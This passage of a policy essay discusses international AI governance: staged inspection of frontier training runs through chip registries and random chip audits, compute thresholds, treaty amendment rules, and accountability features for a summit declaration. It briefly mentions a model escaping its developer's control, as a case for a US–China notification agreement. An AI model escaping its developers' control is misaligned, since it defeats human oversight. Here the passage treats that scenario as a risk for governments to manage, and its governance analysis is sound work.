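Belfield describes how inspection could develop in stages. Companies would first tell their government about planned frontier training runs and submit a risk assessment. Later they might need permission, as they do for a rocket launch. Data centres would report how they use their chips, and each advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry so that auditors could check chips at random. Auditors could also send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to return an answer in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training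 run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. An international agency would then check that each country's system worked.

Belfield thinks such a system could grow out of the testing institutes and the summits. Building it might take years or decades, as the nuclear system did, which is uncomfortably slow for a technology that changes every few months.

### Verification, outsiders and old rules

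Belfield's plan depends on frontier training needing huge amounts of compute. He accepts that it would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced that need or if training could be spread across many sites. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. But suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After five years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3 × 10^24. A thousand H100 chips could finish that in three months, for about $5.4 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. An inspector would have to find those thousand chips among millions doing ordinary work.

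Military AI would also be hard for a treaty to cover. If governments exempted military projects from red lines, as they did in the Council of Europe's convention, the most secret work would escape inspection, but including those projects would mean letting foreigners into their most sensitive laboratories. Natorski cites research on how governments have struggled to agree on autonomous weapons, even within an existing treaty. Governments already have many ideas to consider, as he also cites a count of 47 proposals for international AI institutions.

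Non-members are a smaller problem if the United States and China both join. Those two countries have most of the world's AI compute, so a treaty between them would cover most frontier training. Without either of them, even a treaty with a hundred members would miss a large part of it. Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties achieve less when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text to satisfy everyone. But a two-country treaty would give everyone else no say, even though it would also affect people in countries like Kenya and Brazil.

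The Montreal Protocol partly answers the objection that treaty rules go out of date quickly. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. Amendments to the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, take effect only after every member has accepted them. An AI treaty would need something closer to the Montreal method, but the United States may not want to be bound by a vote it could lose.

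Treaty talks are also expensive, and if they fail, countries have no treaty and their officials have lost time they could have spent on other work. A narrow agreement seems the better choice. The United States and China could start by agreeing to tell each other quickly when a model escapes its developer's control, which would need less inspection than a cap on training.

### What should a limit measure?

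A limit on dangerous abilities would be the most direct rule, but Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then somebody may have stolen the model or used it to do harm. Governments therefore use training compute as a stand-in, since a company can estimate it before training starts. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

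A treaty could require companies to declare training runs in advance if they exceed a set amount of compute, and could use tests for dangerous abilities to decide whether a company may release the model. Governments would then have to agree on which test results make a model too dangerous to release, which they have not managed to do since the Seoul summit.

### What a declaration could borrow

Governments could add most of the useful features of a treaty to the Geneva declaration without making it law. The table gives some examples.

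| Feature | What the declaration could say | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Each government will name the office responsible for each promise by the end of 2027 | Governments can name an office and give it no staff |
| Reporting | Each government will publish what it did, in a common format | The WHO's recruitment code had reporting and changed little |
| Outside review | Independent experts will check the reports and publish their findings | Reviewers need access and money |
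| Fixed return date | The next summit will begin with the promises from this one | A new host may want a new theme |
| Money first | Donors will pay into a compute fund before the declaration names it | Fewer governments may offer anything |
| Loss of a benefit | A government that does not report will lose its seat on the fund's board | The threat works only if the seat is worth having |

Leading AI developers agreed to report under the G7's voluntary code of conduct (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). Governments have not made a similar commitment at the AI summits.

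Governments tend to rate themselves generously, so self-reporting needs a check. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* cites a review that favours combining self-reporting with independent assessment. Countries' assessments of their own readiness for epidemics are often doubted, and the outside evaluations meant to fix this see limited use because they are voluntary. A summit could avoid that problem by reviewing every endorser in turn, starting with the host.

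The last two rows of the table probably matter most, given what Poirier and Hoffman found about enforcement. A government that has already paid for chips cannot quietly drop its promise, and other governments can take away a government's seat on a board. Neither measure needs a treaty. Inspecting a company's data centre is harder, because a declaration gives an inspector no right to enter private property. The host country would have to pass a law allowing inspections, but it could do so before any treaty existed, as part of a political agreement like Stockholm's.
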